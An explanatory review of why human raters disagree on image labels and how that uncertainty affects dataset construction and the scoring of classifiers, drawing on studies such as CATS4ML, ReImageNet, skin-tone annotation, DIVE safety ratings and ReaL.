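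Missing information can also produce agreement. Sucar and colleagues used Galaxy Zoo 1, in which volunteers gave an average of 38 votes on the shape of each galaxy. Small, faint or distant spiral galaxies tend to look elliptical because their arms are not visible, so volunteers were likely to label them that way. The project corrected the vote shares using the galaxies' distances, assuming that the true mix of shapes stays the same across the survey.

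Some researchers leave out disputed pictures, which hides how difficult some pictures are to classify. Sucar and colleagues' classifier was over 99% accurate when they used galaxies that volunteers largely agreed on, but its accuracy was low on the most difficult galaxies.

### Asking the same person again

If two raters disagree, they may hold different views, or each may be unsure. One way to tell which is to show a rater the same picture again after enough time for them to forget their first answer.

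In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) compared the labels one of them gave the same webcam pictures of Mount Fuji at two different times. The labels described how visible the mountain was (Perfect, Clear, Cloudy or Obscured), with Bad for unusable pictures. The researcher labelled a reference set in May 2025 and relabelled 232 of those pictures in August. The new label differed from the old one 54% of the time.

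That figure probably overstates how inconsistently the researcher labelled the pictures. The reference set had no Bad label, and only 161 of the 232 pictures received one of the four visibility labels both times. The other 71 presumably became Bad, and they make up more than half of the roughly 125 changes. About a third of the 161 changed, mostly to a neighbouring label.

The researchers also compared the reference labels with votes from the people they had hired, nearly all of them students:

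| | Same researcher, three months apart | Hired raters and the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact label matches | about 66% | 49% |
| Matches or is one step away | 94% | 95% |
| Same side of the line between good (Perfect, Clear) and poor (Cloudy, Obscured) | 89% | 90% |

The hired raters agreed with the researcher on the choice between good and poor about as often as the researcher's second attempt agreed with the first, so there is no sign of a lasting difference of opinion. They agreed less often on the exact labels, apparently because they drew the boundary between Cloudy and Obscured in a different place. Of the votes on pictures that the researcher had called Cloudy, 59% were for Obscured and only 21% for Cloudy. A clearer definition might correct this. These comparisons rest on one person's second attempt and may not cover the same pictures, so small gaps mean little.

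The same comparison works for a single picture. If a panel splits 60:40 between two labels, two different raters give the same label 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If raters also repeat their own answers only about 52% of the time, each is in effect choosing at random with 60:40 odds. If they repeat them 95% of the time, the panel contains two groups with settled views.

### Known answers, missing context and discussion

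A rater who changes their mind about an image may be careless, or the image may be ambiguous. Items with known answers help to show which. A rater who labels plain sparrows correctly but changes their mind about a distant shape is probably paying attention. Schmarje and colleagues, who collected about 250,000 judgments on images of vertebrae, tested their annotators on a small set with precise labels and discarded all the work of one who failed. They recommend a pass mark between 60% and 80%. The test items must have answers that nobody would dispute, or the test will exclude people because they understand a label differently.

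An "unsure" option lets raters report that they cannot tell. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, collected more detail by asking raters to mark a range on a scale. A wide range means that a rater is uncertain, and narrow ranges that don't overlap mean that confident raters disagree. The researchers added context when raters were uncertain, and had other people discuss the item and write a guideline for future raters when raters disagreed.

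They tested the idea on 50 pairs of words, rated for similarity, and 50 online comments, rated for toxicity. Context reduced uncertainty by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments in the tenth of items that had been most uncertain. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments in the tenth with the most disagreement. Each of these groups had only five items per task, and items chosen for extreme scores usually look less extreme when new people rate them. But the other remedy produced no significant reduction on the same items, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

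Adding context to all the items worked less well. It reduced uncertainty but slightly increased disagreement, though the increase was not statistically significant. For an image, the context might be the uncropped photograph, its date or its caption.

Discussion can show whether people change their minds when they hear each other's reasons. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that someone had lived or died in a place. The researchers put workers into groups of three with one dissenter. Each group discussed the case in two rounds of text chat, and then each member privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", an option that reduced the pressure to agree.

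Across 308 groups, members were less likely to agree when they blamed their disagreement on a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or taste. If everyone in a group blamed a fuzzy definition, the odds of agreement were about a quarter of those in a group where nobody did. For taste, the odds were about a ninth. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have chosen them to explain why they had failed to agree.

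Agreement was also more likely when one member wrote much more than the others. That person may have had the best argument or may have worn the others down. Discussion can improve answers when there is a right one. In *Cicero* (2019), a live discussion system raised workers' accuracy on a text task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems. Researchers who use discussion should still keep the original votes, because later agreement may hide how people first understood the question.

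Both experiments used text. Schaekermann and colleagues considered images but postponed them because it is harder for people to point out evidence in a picture during a live discussion.

### Two pictures with the same 60:40 split

In an invented example, 50 people judge whether the label "bird" fits two pictures. One shows a dark shape far out on a lake, and the other shows a roast chicken. Each gets 30 yes votes and 20 no votes. A simple majority accepts both labels, the 66% rule calls both ambiguous, and the vote shares and entropy are identical. Nothing calculated from these totals can tell the pictures apart, but further tests can:

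| Test | Shape on the lake | Roast chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only raters who passed the known-answer items | Still about 60:40 | Still about 60:40 |
| Offer "unsure" | 32 of 50 choose it | 2 of 50 choose it |
| Ask the same people a month later | 27 of 50 repeat their answer | 47 of 50 repeat their answer |
| Show a sharper photograph | 49 of 50 say yes | No change |
| Say that "bird" means a living animal | No change | 48 of 50 say no |

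The first three tests take little extra work, because known-answer items and an "unsure" option can be part of the original task and a repeat requires only one more vote per person. Context and discussion take more work, so it makes sense to save them for pictures on which raters still disagree.

The shape on the lake is a bird, so the label should be "yes" once the sharper photograph is available. Without that photograph, the 60% is the share of people who guessed "bird", which may differ from the probability that the shape is one. If 90 out of 100 such shapes turn out to be birds, a well-calibrated classifier should answer 90%, and training it on the votes would make its answer too low.

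For the roast chicken, the 60% is only the share of the panel who use "bird" for a cooked chicken, and there is no hidden fact for the classifier to estimate.

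## When people dispute what a concept covers

If raters disagree about whether a photo of a roast chicken shows a bird, whoever runs the labelling task can settle it by telling them whether "bird" includes cooked ones. Instructions can't settle every split vote, though. They can't help a rater see who is a physician, and a rule about which pictures are offensive may only lead people to argue with whoever wrote it.

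### Four sources of a split vote

Careful raters who can all see the same picture may still divide for at least four reasons:

| Why raters divide | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing visual evidence | People in white coats, labelled "physician" | A caption or the name of the workplace |
| Vague boundary | A teenager, labelled "child" | A cut-off, such as an age |
| Unspecified question | A painting, labelled "bird" | An instruction on whether paintings count |
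| Dispute over meaning or values | A picture that offends some viewers, labelled "harmful" | A decision that some people may reject |

The people in white coats either are physicians or are not, but the photograph doesn't show which. "Unsure" was the most common answer in every country, as one would expect when no rater has the evidence to decide.

The disagreement over a photograph of a festive meal labelled "Thanksgiving" is harder to interpret. Only 8% of American raters rejected the label, and no Canadian or Indian rater did. The rest answered yes or unsure, and they may all have thought the meal was probably a Thanksgiving dinner and differed only in how certain they had to be before saying yes. But Parrish and colleagues also ask whether "Thanksgiving" is "just a nicely-dressed turkey". Knowing the date of the photograph would not settle that question, because it is about what the concept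 covers.

More facts may not settle whether someone is a "child". A birth certificate can show that somebody is 15, but not whether a 15-year-old counts as a child. The CATS4ML organisers included the label partly because people can interpret it broadly, and 88 of its 504 image-label pairs (17%) were ambiguous. Not all of these pairs are borderline cases of the concept. For one picture that stayed ambiguous under both versions of the task, most raters attributed the machine's error to an unusual depiction of the child, which was a separate option from the meaning of the word.

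Raters looking at a painted bird, a team mascot or a roast chicken may instead be unsure what the researchers want to count, even if they agree about everything in the picture and how people ordinarily use the word "bird". Researchers can test this directly by telling raters what to count. The guidelines for the machine question came close to doing so by mentioning artistic depictions, which may explain why one artistic bird became a clear yes.

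CATS4ML contains little evidence about disputes over values, because its organisers avoided sensitive subjects. They expected cultures to interpret "athlete" differently, but even that label seldom proved ambiguous. A picture for which the machine accepted the label "construction worker" may be closer to a dispute over meaning. Five of the 14 raters who reviewed that answer gave the label's ambiguity as a reason for the error.

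Parrish and colleagues counted the reasons raters gave for machine errors on 4,671 pairs that had a clear verdict, but did not sort the 4,104 ambiguous pairs by cause. At least a quarter of the raters blamed an ambiguous label for 117 of the clear pairs and an artistic depiction for 59. Both reasons were rare, but they could be much more common among the ambiguous pairs, since people mostly agreed on the clear ones.

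### Bird drawings in three countries

Two of the disputed pictures are drawings labelled "bird", one of which shows only a skeleton. The table compares them with the two pictures that seem to lack evidence. Each cell gives the percentages of yes, unsure and no votes.

| Picture | United States | Canada | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drawing, "bird" | 67 / 17 / 17 | 20 / 20 / 60 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
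| Second drawing, "bird" | 92 / 0 / 8 | 40 / 60 / 0 | 0 / 86 / 14 |
| Festive meal, "Thanksgiving" | 42 / 50 / 8 | 40 / 60 / 0 | 25 / 75 / 0 |
| White coats, "physician" | 25 / 50 / 25 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 29 / 57 / 14 |

The share of "unsure" votes on the drawings ranged from 0% in one country to 86% in another, more likely because the groups had different ideas about whether a drawing counts than because raters lacked evidence or had a general habit of answering "unsure". Every rater saw the same drawings, and the Indian raters answered "unsure" for the white coats about as often as everyone else. Parrish and colleagues suggest cultural context as the reason. But the raters were professionals, and one pool may have learned a rule about drawings from earlier jobs. Pictures that divide the countries this way may also be rare, since agreement scores for the whole collection differ little between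 countries.

Some of the percentages do not fit the stated panels of seven Americans, five Canadians and seven Indians. With seven raters, the possible shares are 0, 14, 29, 43, 57, 71, 86 and 100%. None of the four American rows fits these shares, but all four fit a panel of 12 (92%, for example, is 11 out of 12). The Indian figures for the meal do not fit a panel of seven either, though they would fit one of four, eight or 12.

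The most common answer about the second drawing depends on how many people from each country voted. The paper reports that it was "yes". With 12 Americans, there would be 13 yes votes, nine unsure and two no. With seven, there could be at most nine yes votes, which would only tie with "unsure", so the published result suggests that more Americans voted than the paper states. If each country counted equally, "unsure" would lead "yes" by 49% to 44%.

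### Is a single gold standard possible?

Parrish and colleagues conclude that there "is not, and cannot be, one singular 'gold standard'" for a labelling task, however simple the task seems. They mean that no one set of labels can serve as the right answers for everyone. They state this as a recommendation and do not argue for it step by step, but their results suggest an argument like this:

1. People's answers to the same image-label pair vary with the rater and the wording of the task, even for a word as plain as "bird".
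2. Every labelling task has some variation of this kind.
3. No group of raters and no wording is correct in itself.
4. Therefore, no single set of labels is correct.

CATS4ML supports the first premise, with stronger evidence about wording than about country, but it can't establish the second. Although participants chose the pictures for their difficulty, raters reached a clear verdict on 62% of the pairs. Changing the wording hardly ever turned a clear yes into a clear no or the reverse.

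Disagreement among raters also doesn't show that there is no right answer. Raters disagree about the people in white coats, even though those people have definite jobs. Raters can also agree on a wrong answer, as crowd workers did when they labeled cubs of other species "kit fox". In both cases there is a correct label, but voting didn't identify it.

Suppose raters look for living birds in one task and for anything that depicts a bird in another. A painting of a bird is a no in the first task and a yes in the second, and both answers are correct because the questions differ. Each question can have its own gold standard, but a gold standard for the word "bird" requires some statement of what the word covers or what the labels are for.

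This weaker conclusion is well supported and fits better with what Parrish and colleagues do. They use the clear verdicts as a standard for scoring six models. They also recommend recruiting raters from the communities a model will affect, which makes sense only if some panels suit a purpose better than others.

Their other advice applies however strong the claim is. They suggest looking for the sources of ambiguity in each dataset, measuring that ambiguity, and tracking differences between sessions, interfaces and rater pools. They also suggest comparing answers by raters' location, gender, age and ability. CATS4ML recorded only the raters' country, so its data allow only the comparison by location.

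### What a definition can settle

The ReImageNet project shows how far stated rules can go. Volkov and colleagues kept running into questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Instead of excluding such cases, they had annotators label the object as usual and add a tag:

- *Rendition* marks a toy, drawing, sculpture or other imitation.
- *Reflection* marks an object seen in a mirror or in water.
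- *Text-recognition* marks an object that people can identify only by reading words in the picture.
- *Crowd* marks five or more objects of the same class, which share one box.
- *Dominant* marks an object that a viewer notices immediately.

Tagging renditions lets the people who use the data decide whether to count them. Someone building a bird counter for a nature reserve can drop them, while someone building a photo search may want to keep them. A rule that allows only photographs of real things, like the one Tsipras and colleagues gave their raters, would also have made answers consistent, but it would have left ImageNet's "triceratops" class empty, since every picture of a triceratops is a rendition.

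Tags also let researchers score the difficult cases separately, which can show differences between models. Among pictures with one class, 410 have only the rendition tag, used for things like toys and drawings. The classifier EfficientNetV2 correctly labels 89% of all single-class pictures but 79% of these, while the language model GPT-5.4 drops just from 78% to 76%.

Written rules also settled disputes about overlapping words. When one class included another, as "tusker" includes elephants, annotators used the more specific one. They labelled both a keyboard and its space bar, and could choose either of two near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook", as long as they were consistent.

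A definition cannot settle which label is right when the picture lacks the evidence needed to apply it. In two ImageNet pictures, people have a white cream on their skin. Annotators chose body paint for one because the person has stripes on the face and the background looks like a festival. They chose sunscreen for the other because it shows a woman in a bikini and sun hat on a beach. Volkov and colleagues call these choices educated guesses and say that either label could apply to both pictures.

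A definition can also replace one difficulty with another. If "child" means anybody under 18, the boundary is no longer vague, but raters have to guess whether somebody is 17 or 19, which a photograph seldom shows. Numbers work better when raters can check them in the picture. Under ReImageNet's rule, for example, five dogs make a crowd, and raters can count the dogs. The rule for dominant objects is much looser. Annotators decided that a doormat filling most of one picture was not dominant but that a small hockey puck in another was. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that annotators still varied in their use of this tag.

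In ReImageNet, the annotators and researchers settled difficult definitions in a group chat. The annotators all came from Europe (Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia). They used online material to study unfamiliar classes such as the abaya, a loose robe worn by many Muslim women, and the team acknowledges that some cultural nuance may be lost. A mistake in a shared definition affects every picture of the class, and checking whether annotators agree will not reveal it, because they all follow the same definition.

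Anyone can propose corrections to ReImageNet's published definitions, which is a reasonable safeguard for labels like "ear of corn" or "abaya". For a word like "bird", developers can usually choose a definition based on what the system is for, and people who want something else can use the tags. It is harder to say who may define a category that describes people or covers what counts as harmful to them.

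### Skin tone on a ten-point scale

Researchers label skin tone to check whether image systems work equally well for people with lighter and darker skin. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a scale of ten tones for this kind of work. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues tested whether people use the scale consistently. They had 1,515 photographs of 19 people covering all ten tones. For each person, Monk chose the picture that best showed their skin tone and approved its label, and the team paired it with one taken in more difficult light.

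The choice of experts depended on how one understood the question. In a pilot, dermatologists tended to estimate the colour of skin hidden under clothing, which would be sensible in a clinic. But the researchers wanted to know how a person's skin looks to others, so they recruited five portrait photographers in India and five in the United States. Each photographer judged the better-lit pictures first and the more difficult ones about a week later.

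The Indian photographers placed one person between tones 3 and 5, and the Americans placed the same person between 5 and 7. Monk's label was 6. But the study compared the two countries on 36 pictures and found a significant difference on only three, two of which showed this person. Chance alone would produce about two, so the photographers' ratings alone are weak evidence of a regional difference.

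In the much larger main experiment, trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated every photograph, with five people from each country, or 25 ratings per picture. Within each country, consistency across all the pictures of a person was between 0.86 and 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Consistency was high partly because the 19 people range from very light to very dark, and such large differences are easy to rank. Ratings still differed between countries by more than chance would explain, and they differed again on 86,809 faces from Open Images.

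The differences seem to have been modest. In every country, the middle rating differed from Monk's label by less than one point on average. When Schumann and colleagues combined the ratings from all five countries, the result was within one point of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. Giving everyone the same tone would have come that close for at most seven of them.

Comparing raters with Monk tests whether they use the scale as its designer intended. It doesn't show that Monk sees skin tone correctly or that a Ghanaian or Hungarian rater who differs from him by a point is wrong. A shared convention may be enough for a fairness check, as long as regional differences in ratings are smaller than the differences between the groups being compared. An error of one point would probably matter little in a study that divides people into light, medium and dark, except near the dividing lines.

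Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two raters in each of at least five regions, especially for difficult pictures. If a system will serve one known region, they suggest considering raters from that region. They present this second suggestion as a hypothesis that needs more study. Their own crowd ratings cost about $780,000.

### Whether a generated picture is harmful

Harm, unlike skin tone, has no agreed scale and no designer whose intention people can consult. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected judgments of 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the picture an image generator produced from it. The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge in which people looked for innocent-seeming prompts that lead to unsafe pictures. The new dataset, DIVE, covers biased, violent and sexually explicit content.

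The 637 raters lived in the United States or Britain. The team recruited them in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Each rater judged about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 ratings. Raters said how harmful they found the picture and how harmful they thought others would find it. If they were unsure about their own view, they could say that the picture made no sense to them or that they lacked the cultural context. These options help to separate missing knowledge from a difference in values.

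Average scores on a scale from 0 to 4 were as follows:

| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Age made almost no difference to these averages. The other gaps are real but small compared with the variation between individuals. The probability that a rating by a Black rater is higher than one by a white rater is 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women and men, it is 0.55.

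When people judge the effect on others, the gaps narrow to 0.53 for Black and white raters and 0.52 for women and men. Asking two questions instead of one showed that part of the apparent dispute was about personal reactions. Black and female raters may also have given higher scores partly because more of the pictures were about people like them. Among ethnic groups, the prompts referred disproportionately to Black people, and they mentioned women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys.

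Inter-rater reliability was only 0.24 overall and hardly higher within most groups. Women agreed with one another at 0.25 and with men at 0.24. Black raters aged 18 to 27 were the most cohesive group, at 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else, but even they often disagreed with one another. The figures are low partly because the team favoured selecting pairs that had already divided earlier raters.

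Rastogi and colleagues also simulated small safety panels. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and counted the pairs that the group would usually call unsafe and the others safe. For Black, Latinx and South Asian raters, the counts were each between 24 and 28 of the 450 bias pairs. These counts deserve some caution because a pair had only about six ratings from each ethnic group. Repeatedly drawing five of them mostly reused the same few people, so it cannot show whether another six would have answered similarly.

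The study also found that trained "policy raters", who had judged the pairs earlier under written safety guidelines, missed many bias problems that the diverse panel reported. This comparison exaggerates how often policy raters would miss problems in the original collection. Their majority vote was "unsafe" for 53% of pairs in that collection but only 24% of those selected for the study, because the selection favoured split votes and cases where policy raters had overruled the person who submitted the picture. The two panels also answered different questions, since a picture can comply with a policy and still offend many people. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of experience.

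Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) later analysed DIVE and seven other datasets in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. Besides age, gender and ethnicity, they considered culture, grouping raters' countries by the values their populations express in surveys. These cultural zones helped to predict safety ratings even after the researchers controlled for demographics. But on average, cultural zones and demographics each accounted for only about 5% of the differences between raters. The researchers also estimated that about 10% of items would pass as safe even though people from some cultural background would judge them unsafe. These two findings are compatible because a small difference between groups can change the verdict on a borderline picture.

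### Four ways to handle a disputed pair

**Defining the term** is usually the easiest policy and the best one for paintings and mascots. It makes labels consistent and lets readers check what they mean. For harm, a definition can make raters agree without persuading anybody that it is right. On average, about four of the five policy raters gave the same answer, but that doesn't settle whether their guidelines covered the harms that other people saw. A written policy is still useful because critics can see which rule they object to.

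**Reporting results by group.** For the second bird drawing, 92% of American raters accepted the label and no Indian rater did, which a single figure of 54% yes would hide. With separate figures, readers can see this difference and weight the groups as they think right. Separate figures also require many more votes. If a group is evenly divided and six of its members vote, the standard error is 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes 25 votes per group, or 125 per picture for five groups, about four times what DIVE collected.

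Groups can also be too broad to be informative. DIVE's "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians, and its "East Asian" group included people from the Middle East. Even with better categories, a group's average would not reliably predict any one member's view, because people in the same group agreed so little.

**One option is to choose raters from the people affected.** People who live with a stereotype may recognise it when others miss it, and they have a claim to be heard about a system that will be used on them. *Going PLACES* (2026) gives some support to the idea that they notice more. Participants in four regions submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful generated pictures. Stereotypes and bias were the most common kind of harm, while sexually explicit pictures made up only a small share. The paper compares this collection with Adversarial Nibbler, but one person submitted much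 of the material found only in Adversarial Nibbler, so the contrast partly reflects that person's interests.

Being affected does not help with every dispute. Patients have a stake in who counts as a physician, but they can't identify one from a white coat any better than other people. It can also be unclear who is affected. A stereotyped picture of Nigerian workers affects the people it depicts, the people who see it and anyone those viewers later treat differently. These people will not all agree, as the low reliability within DIVE's groups shows. Rating pictures can also be distressing, perhaps most of all for the people they demean. DIVE's raters saw the prompt first and could then skip the picture.

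CATS4ML leaves its ambiguous pairs undecided. This is the most accurate record when the evidence is missing, because any verdict on the white coats, for example, would be a guess. It also avoids scoring a machine against a view that a third or more of the raters did not share. But leaving pairs undecided is a poor substitute for defining the concept. If raters split over paintings only because nobody told them whether paintings count, one sentence in the instructions would make those pairs usable.

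An undecided label is also of little use to a system that has to act, such as a safety filter, which must either show a picture or block it. If the filter's builders leave disputed pictures out of testing, it will still have to show or block similar ones in use, and nobody will have measured whose view its decisions match.

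## Counting machine errors when some labels are uncertain

People who test a classifier can choose which pictures to count, whereas a safety filter has to show or block every one. Parrish and colleagues scored the six models in CATS4ML only on the 6,564 image-label pairs with a clear verdict and left out the 4,104 ambiguous ones. They counted a model as wrong if its yes-or-no answer contradicted the raters' verdict.

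| Models that were wrong | Pairs | Share of clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,784 | 27.2% |
| One | 1,207 | 18.4% |
| Two | 1,426 | 21.7% |
| Three | 578 | 8.8% |
| Four | 472 | 7.2% |
| Five | 387 | 5.9% |
| All six | 710 | 10.8% |

(The published table gives 2.7% for the 472 pairs, apparently a misprint for 7.2%.)

For 72.8% of the clear pairs, at least one of the six models was wrong. This isn't the error rate of any single model, and testing a seventh could raise it but not lower it. The average model was wrong on 35% of the clear pairs.

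For 55% of the 710 pairs that every model got wrong, at least a quarter of the raters blamed a visual similarity, such as a bat that looks like a bird. At least a quarter blamed an unusual depiction for 33% of the pairs and a misleading background for 30%. Developers can try to fix such errors, which is the main advantage of scoring only clear pairs.

### What exclusion hides

Suppose a machine judges 100 pairs. Raters reach a clear verdict on 60 of them, and the machine gets 18 of those wrong. The other 40 are ambiguous. If the testers leave those out, the error rate is 18/60, or 30%.

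That figure describes all 100 pairs only if the machine is wrong about the ambiguous pairs as often as about the clear ones. Nobody can check this without first deciding the correct labels for the ambiguous pairs. The error rate for all 100 pairs could be anywhere from 18%, if the machine is right about all 40 ambiguous pairs, to 58%, if it is wrong about all of them.

The same calculation for CATS4ML gives a range of 22% to 60% for the average model, compared with 35% on the clear pairs alone. To narrow this range, somebody would have to settle some of the uncertain labels, for example by finding a caption or defining "bird", because testing more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help.

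Excluding unclear pairs also changes what the test covers. Raters reached a clear verdict on 52 of the 55 "graduation" pairs but on only 28 of the 215 "coach" pairs. "Coach" therefore falls from 2.0% of the collection to 0.4% of the scored pairs, so a model could recognise coaches very poorly with little effect on its overall score.

### Four scoring rules

Testers can count the 40 ambiguous pairs in several ways. In the table, the raters are unanimous about the clear pairs, nobody is unsure, and on average 45% of raters agree with the machine's answer on an ambiguous pair.

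| Rule | How it counts the 40 ambiguous pairs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | Not at all | 30% |
| Accept any answer that a third of raters gave | 40 correct answers | 18% |
| Give credit by vote share | 18 correct answers and 22 errors | 40% |
| Report bounds | All correct, then all wrong | 18% to 58% |

Accepting any valid label works well for multi-label images like the tape player with a cassette, where either answer is correct. The rule makes much less sense for a disputed yes-or-no pair, because the machine would be marked correct whichever answer it gave.

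It also gets more lenient as the panel grows if a single vote is enough to make an answer valid. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) reports accuracy against the combined vote of three dermatologists and against "at least one" of them. If each rater independently has a 5% chance of making a particular mistake, at least one of three raters will make it 14% of the time, and at least one of 19 will make it 62% of the time. With a large panel, an answer should therefore need a minimum share of the votes to be valid, such as the one-third in the table.

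Under vote-share scoring, a machine earns 0.6 points for a label if 60% of raters agree with it. Its average score is the chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen rater. No machine can score 100% if raters disagree. If the most popular answer to each of the 40 ambiguous pairs has 60% of the votes, the best possible machine earns 24 points on them and has an "error rate" of 16% overall. A machine's score is easier to interpret alongside the maximum possible score.

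When raters divide evenly, both answers get half a point, so an expert and somebody tossing a coin get the same score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point about ordinary accuracy, especially in medicine. If the reference answers are very uncertain, a test may not distinguish an expert from a random labeller, so similar scores for a machine and a doctor don't show that the machine is as good.

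When raters disagree about what a word means, testers can compare the machine's labels with each rater's stable opinion, so that raters' occasional slips don't affect the error count. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* attributes this method to Gordon and colleagues.

When an image has a correct label that isn't known for certain, the credit can instead depend on how likely the machine's answer is to be right. *STABLEVAL* (2026) describes a method that estimates each rater's reliability, as Dawid and Skene did, but keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing one. If "bird" has a probability of 80%, a machine that answers "bird" earns 0.8 points. In the paper's tests, the ways of combining votes gave similar results when raters largely agreed, so the choice of rule matters mainly for collections with many disputed items.

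### ReaL: accepting more than one answer

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, accepted any valid label for a picture and excluded pictures that had none. Accuracy on their Reassessed Labels (ReaL) became a common second score for ImageNet classifiers.

The team began with 19 models and chose six whose suggestions, together with the original labels, covered 97% of the labels experts had found in a sample of 256 pictures. If the models all agreed with the original label, the team kept it, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 validation pictures for human raters to check. Five raters judged the proposed labels for each picture, up to eight at a time. They answered yes if they were 95% sure the label applied, no if they were 95% sure it did not, and maybe otherwise.

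The team combined the answers with the Dawid–Skene method. For animals, it added the original label as a sixth vote, since the raters were not specialists. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The team dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which had no accepted label.

A model scores a point if its top answer is among the accepted labels:

| | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on ReaL |
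|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| BiT-L | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

Noisy Student leads ResNet-50 by 12.3 points on the original labels but by only 7.6 on ReaL. One reason is that the best models had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use, which raises their scores on the original labels without making them better at recognizing objects. For example, pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label on about 30% of these pictures, but Noisy Student matched it on 71%.

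The order of the 30 models in the published results hardly changed, with only two pairs of neighbouring models swapping places. ReaL is therefore more useful for measuring how far apart classifiers are than for deciding which one is better.

Beyer and colleagues also had raters review answers that still counted as mistakes. The raters saw the model's answer, the supposedly correct labels and example pictures, and sorted each case into one of three groups:

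- **Clear mistake:** the model was wrong.
- **Not a mistake:** the model was right, and the label was wrong or incomplete.
- **Undecidable:** the rater could not tell, often because the classes were too similar.

Raters judged errors to be "not a mistake" much more often when the errors were counted against the original labels than against ReaL. Undecidable cases were about equally common in both. Beyer and colleagues suggest that these cases may need experts, so "undecidable" here often reflects the limits of the rater's knowledge rather than ambiguity in the picture.

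### Reviewing mistakes by hand

By 2022 the best models made so few apparent mistakes that experts could examine every one. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, with a panel of five, 676 apparent mistakes their model made on about 20,000 pictures, where its accuracy was 96.3%.

All five panellists judged each of the 221 cases in which the model had given an answer that no earlier reviewer had considered. If they disagreed, they discussed the picture and voted again, and a tie counted as "unclear". Discussion helped because one person sometimes noticed evidence that the others had missed. In one case, the panel confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by identifying a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis.

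For 140 of the 221 new answers, the panel decided that either the answer was right or the reference label was wrong. After a second review of all the remaining cases, the model's accuracy rose to 97.9%.

A newer model, Greedy Soups, then scored 98.1% on the corrected labels. The panel reviewed its 198 new answers and found that 92 were right or had a problematic label, which raised its score to 98.6% and its lead over the older model from 0.2 to 0.7 points. A list of accepted answers therefore favours models whose answers people have already reviewed, because nobody has yet considered a new model's unusual but correct answers.

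The method can also overstate a model's accuracy. The panel reviewed only pictures on which the model disagreed with the label, so it missed those on which both were wrong in the same way. If a picture of another species' cub is labelled "kit fox" and the model gives the same answer, nobody reviews the picture and the answer counts as correct. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

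### Why difficult pictures collect wrong labels

Once models do well on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the pictures that models still get wrong. But a correct answer also counts as an error when the label is wrong, so this method collects mislabeled pictures along with difficult ones.

Guo measured the effect using the corrected labels from ReImageNet and 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet. In the whole validation set, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. There are 1,892 pictures that all 66 classifiers missed, and among those with a settled annotation, 61% of the original labels are wrong.

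Guo explains this with a short formula:

*θ* = *π* × *c* / *f*

Here *π* is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection. A picture is selected if every classifier misses it. The share of all pictures that are selected is *f*, the share of wrongly labelled pictures that are selected is *c*, and the share of selected pictures that are wrongly labelled is *θ*.

For 10,000 pictures, the steps are as follows:

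1. At 11.1%, about 1,110 pictures have a wrong label.
2. About 21% of those survive, which is roughly 230 pictures.
3. Only 3.75% of all 10,000 pictures survive, which is 375.
4. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is therefore 230/375, or 61%.

The selection raises the error rate because it removes correct labels much faster than wrong ones:

| | Missed by one classifier (ResNet-50) | Missed by all 66 |
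|---|---|---|
| All pictures that survive | 23.5% | 3.75% |
| Wrongly labelled pictures that survive | 59% | 21% |
| Correctly labelled pictures that survive | 19% | 1.6% |
| Wrong labels among the survivors | 28% | 61% |

The strict selection excludes most wrongly labelled pictures, probably because at least one classifier has learned the same mistake from its training labels. It excludes an even larger share of correctly labelled pictures, because it keeps only those that all 66 classifiers get wrong.

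Two thirds of the remaining 39% (26% of all survivors) had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model may have named a different one. Only 11% of the survivors were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised, which is the kind of picture a hard test needs.

ReaL gives a similar result, even though the two relabelling projects disagree about one label in seven. With ReaL, 15.7% of labels are wrong overall and 69% are wrong among those that remained. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of 10,000 pictures, the share of wrong labels rose from 12% overall to 67% among those that remained.

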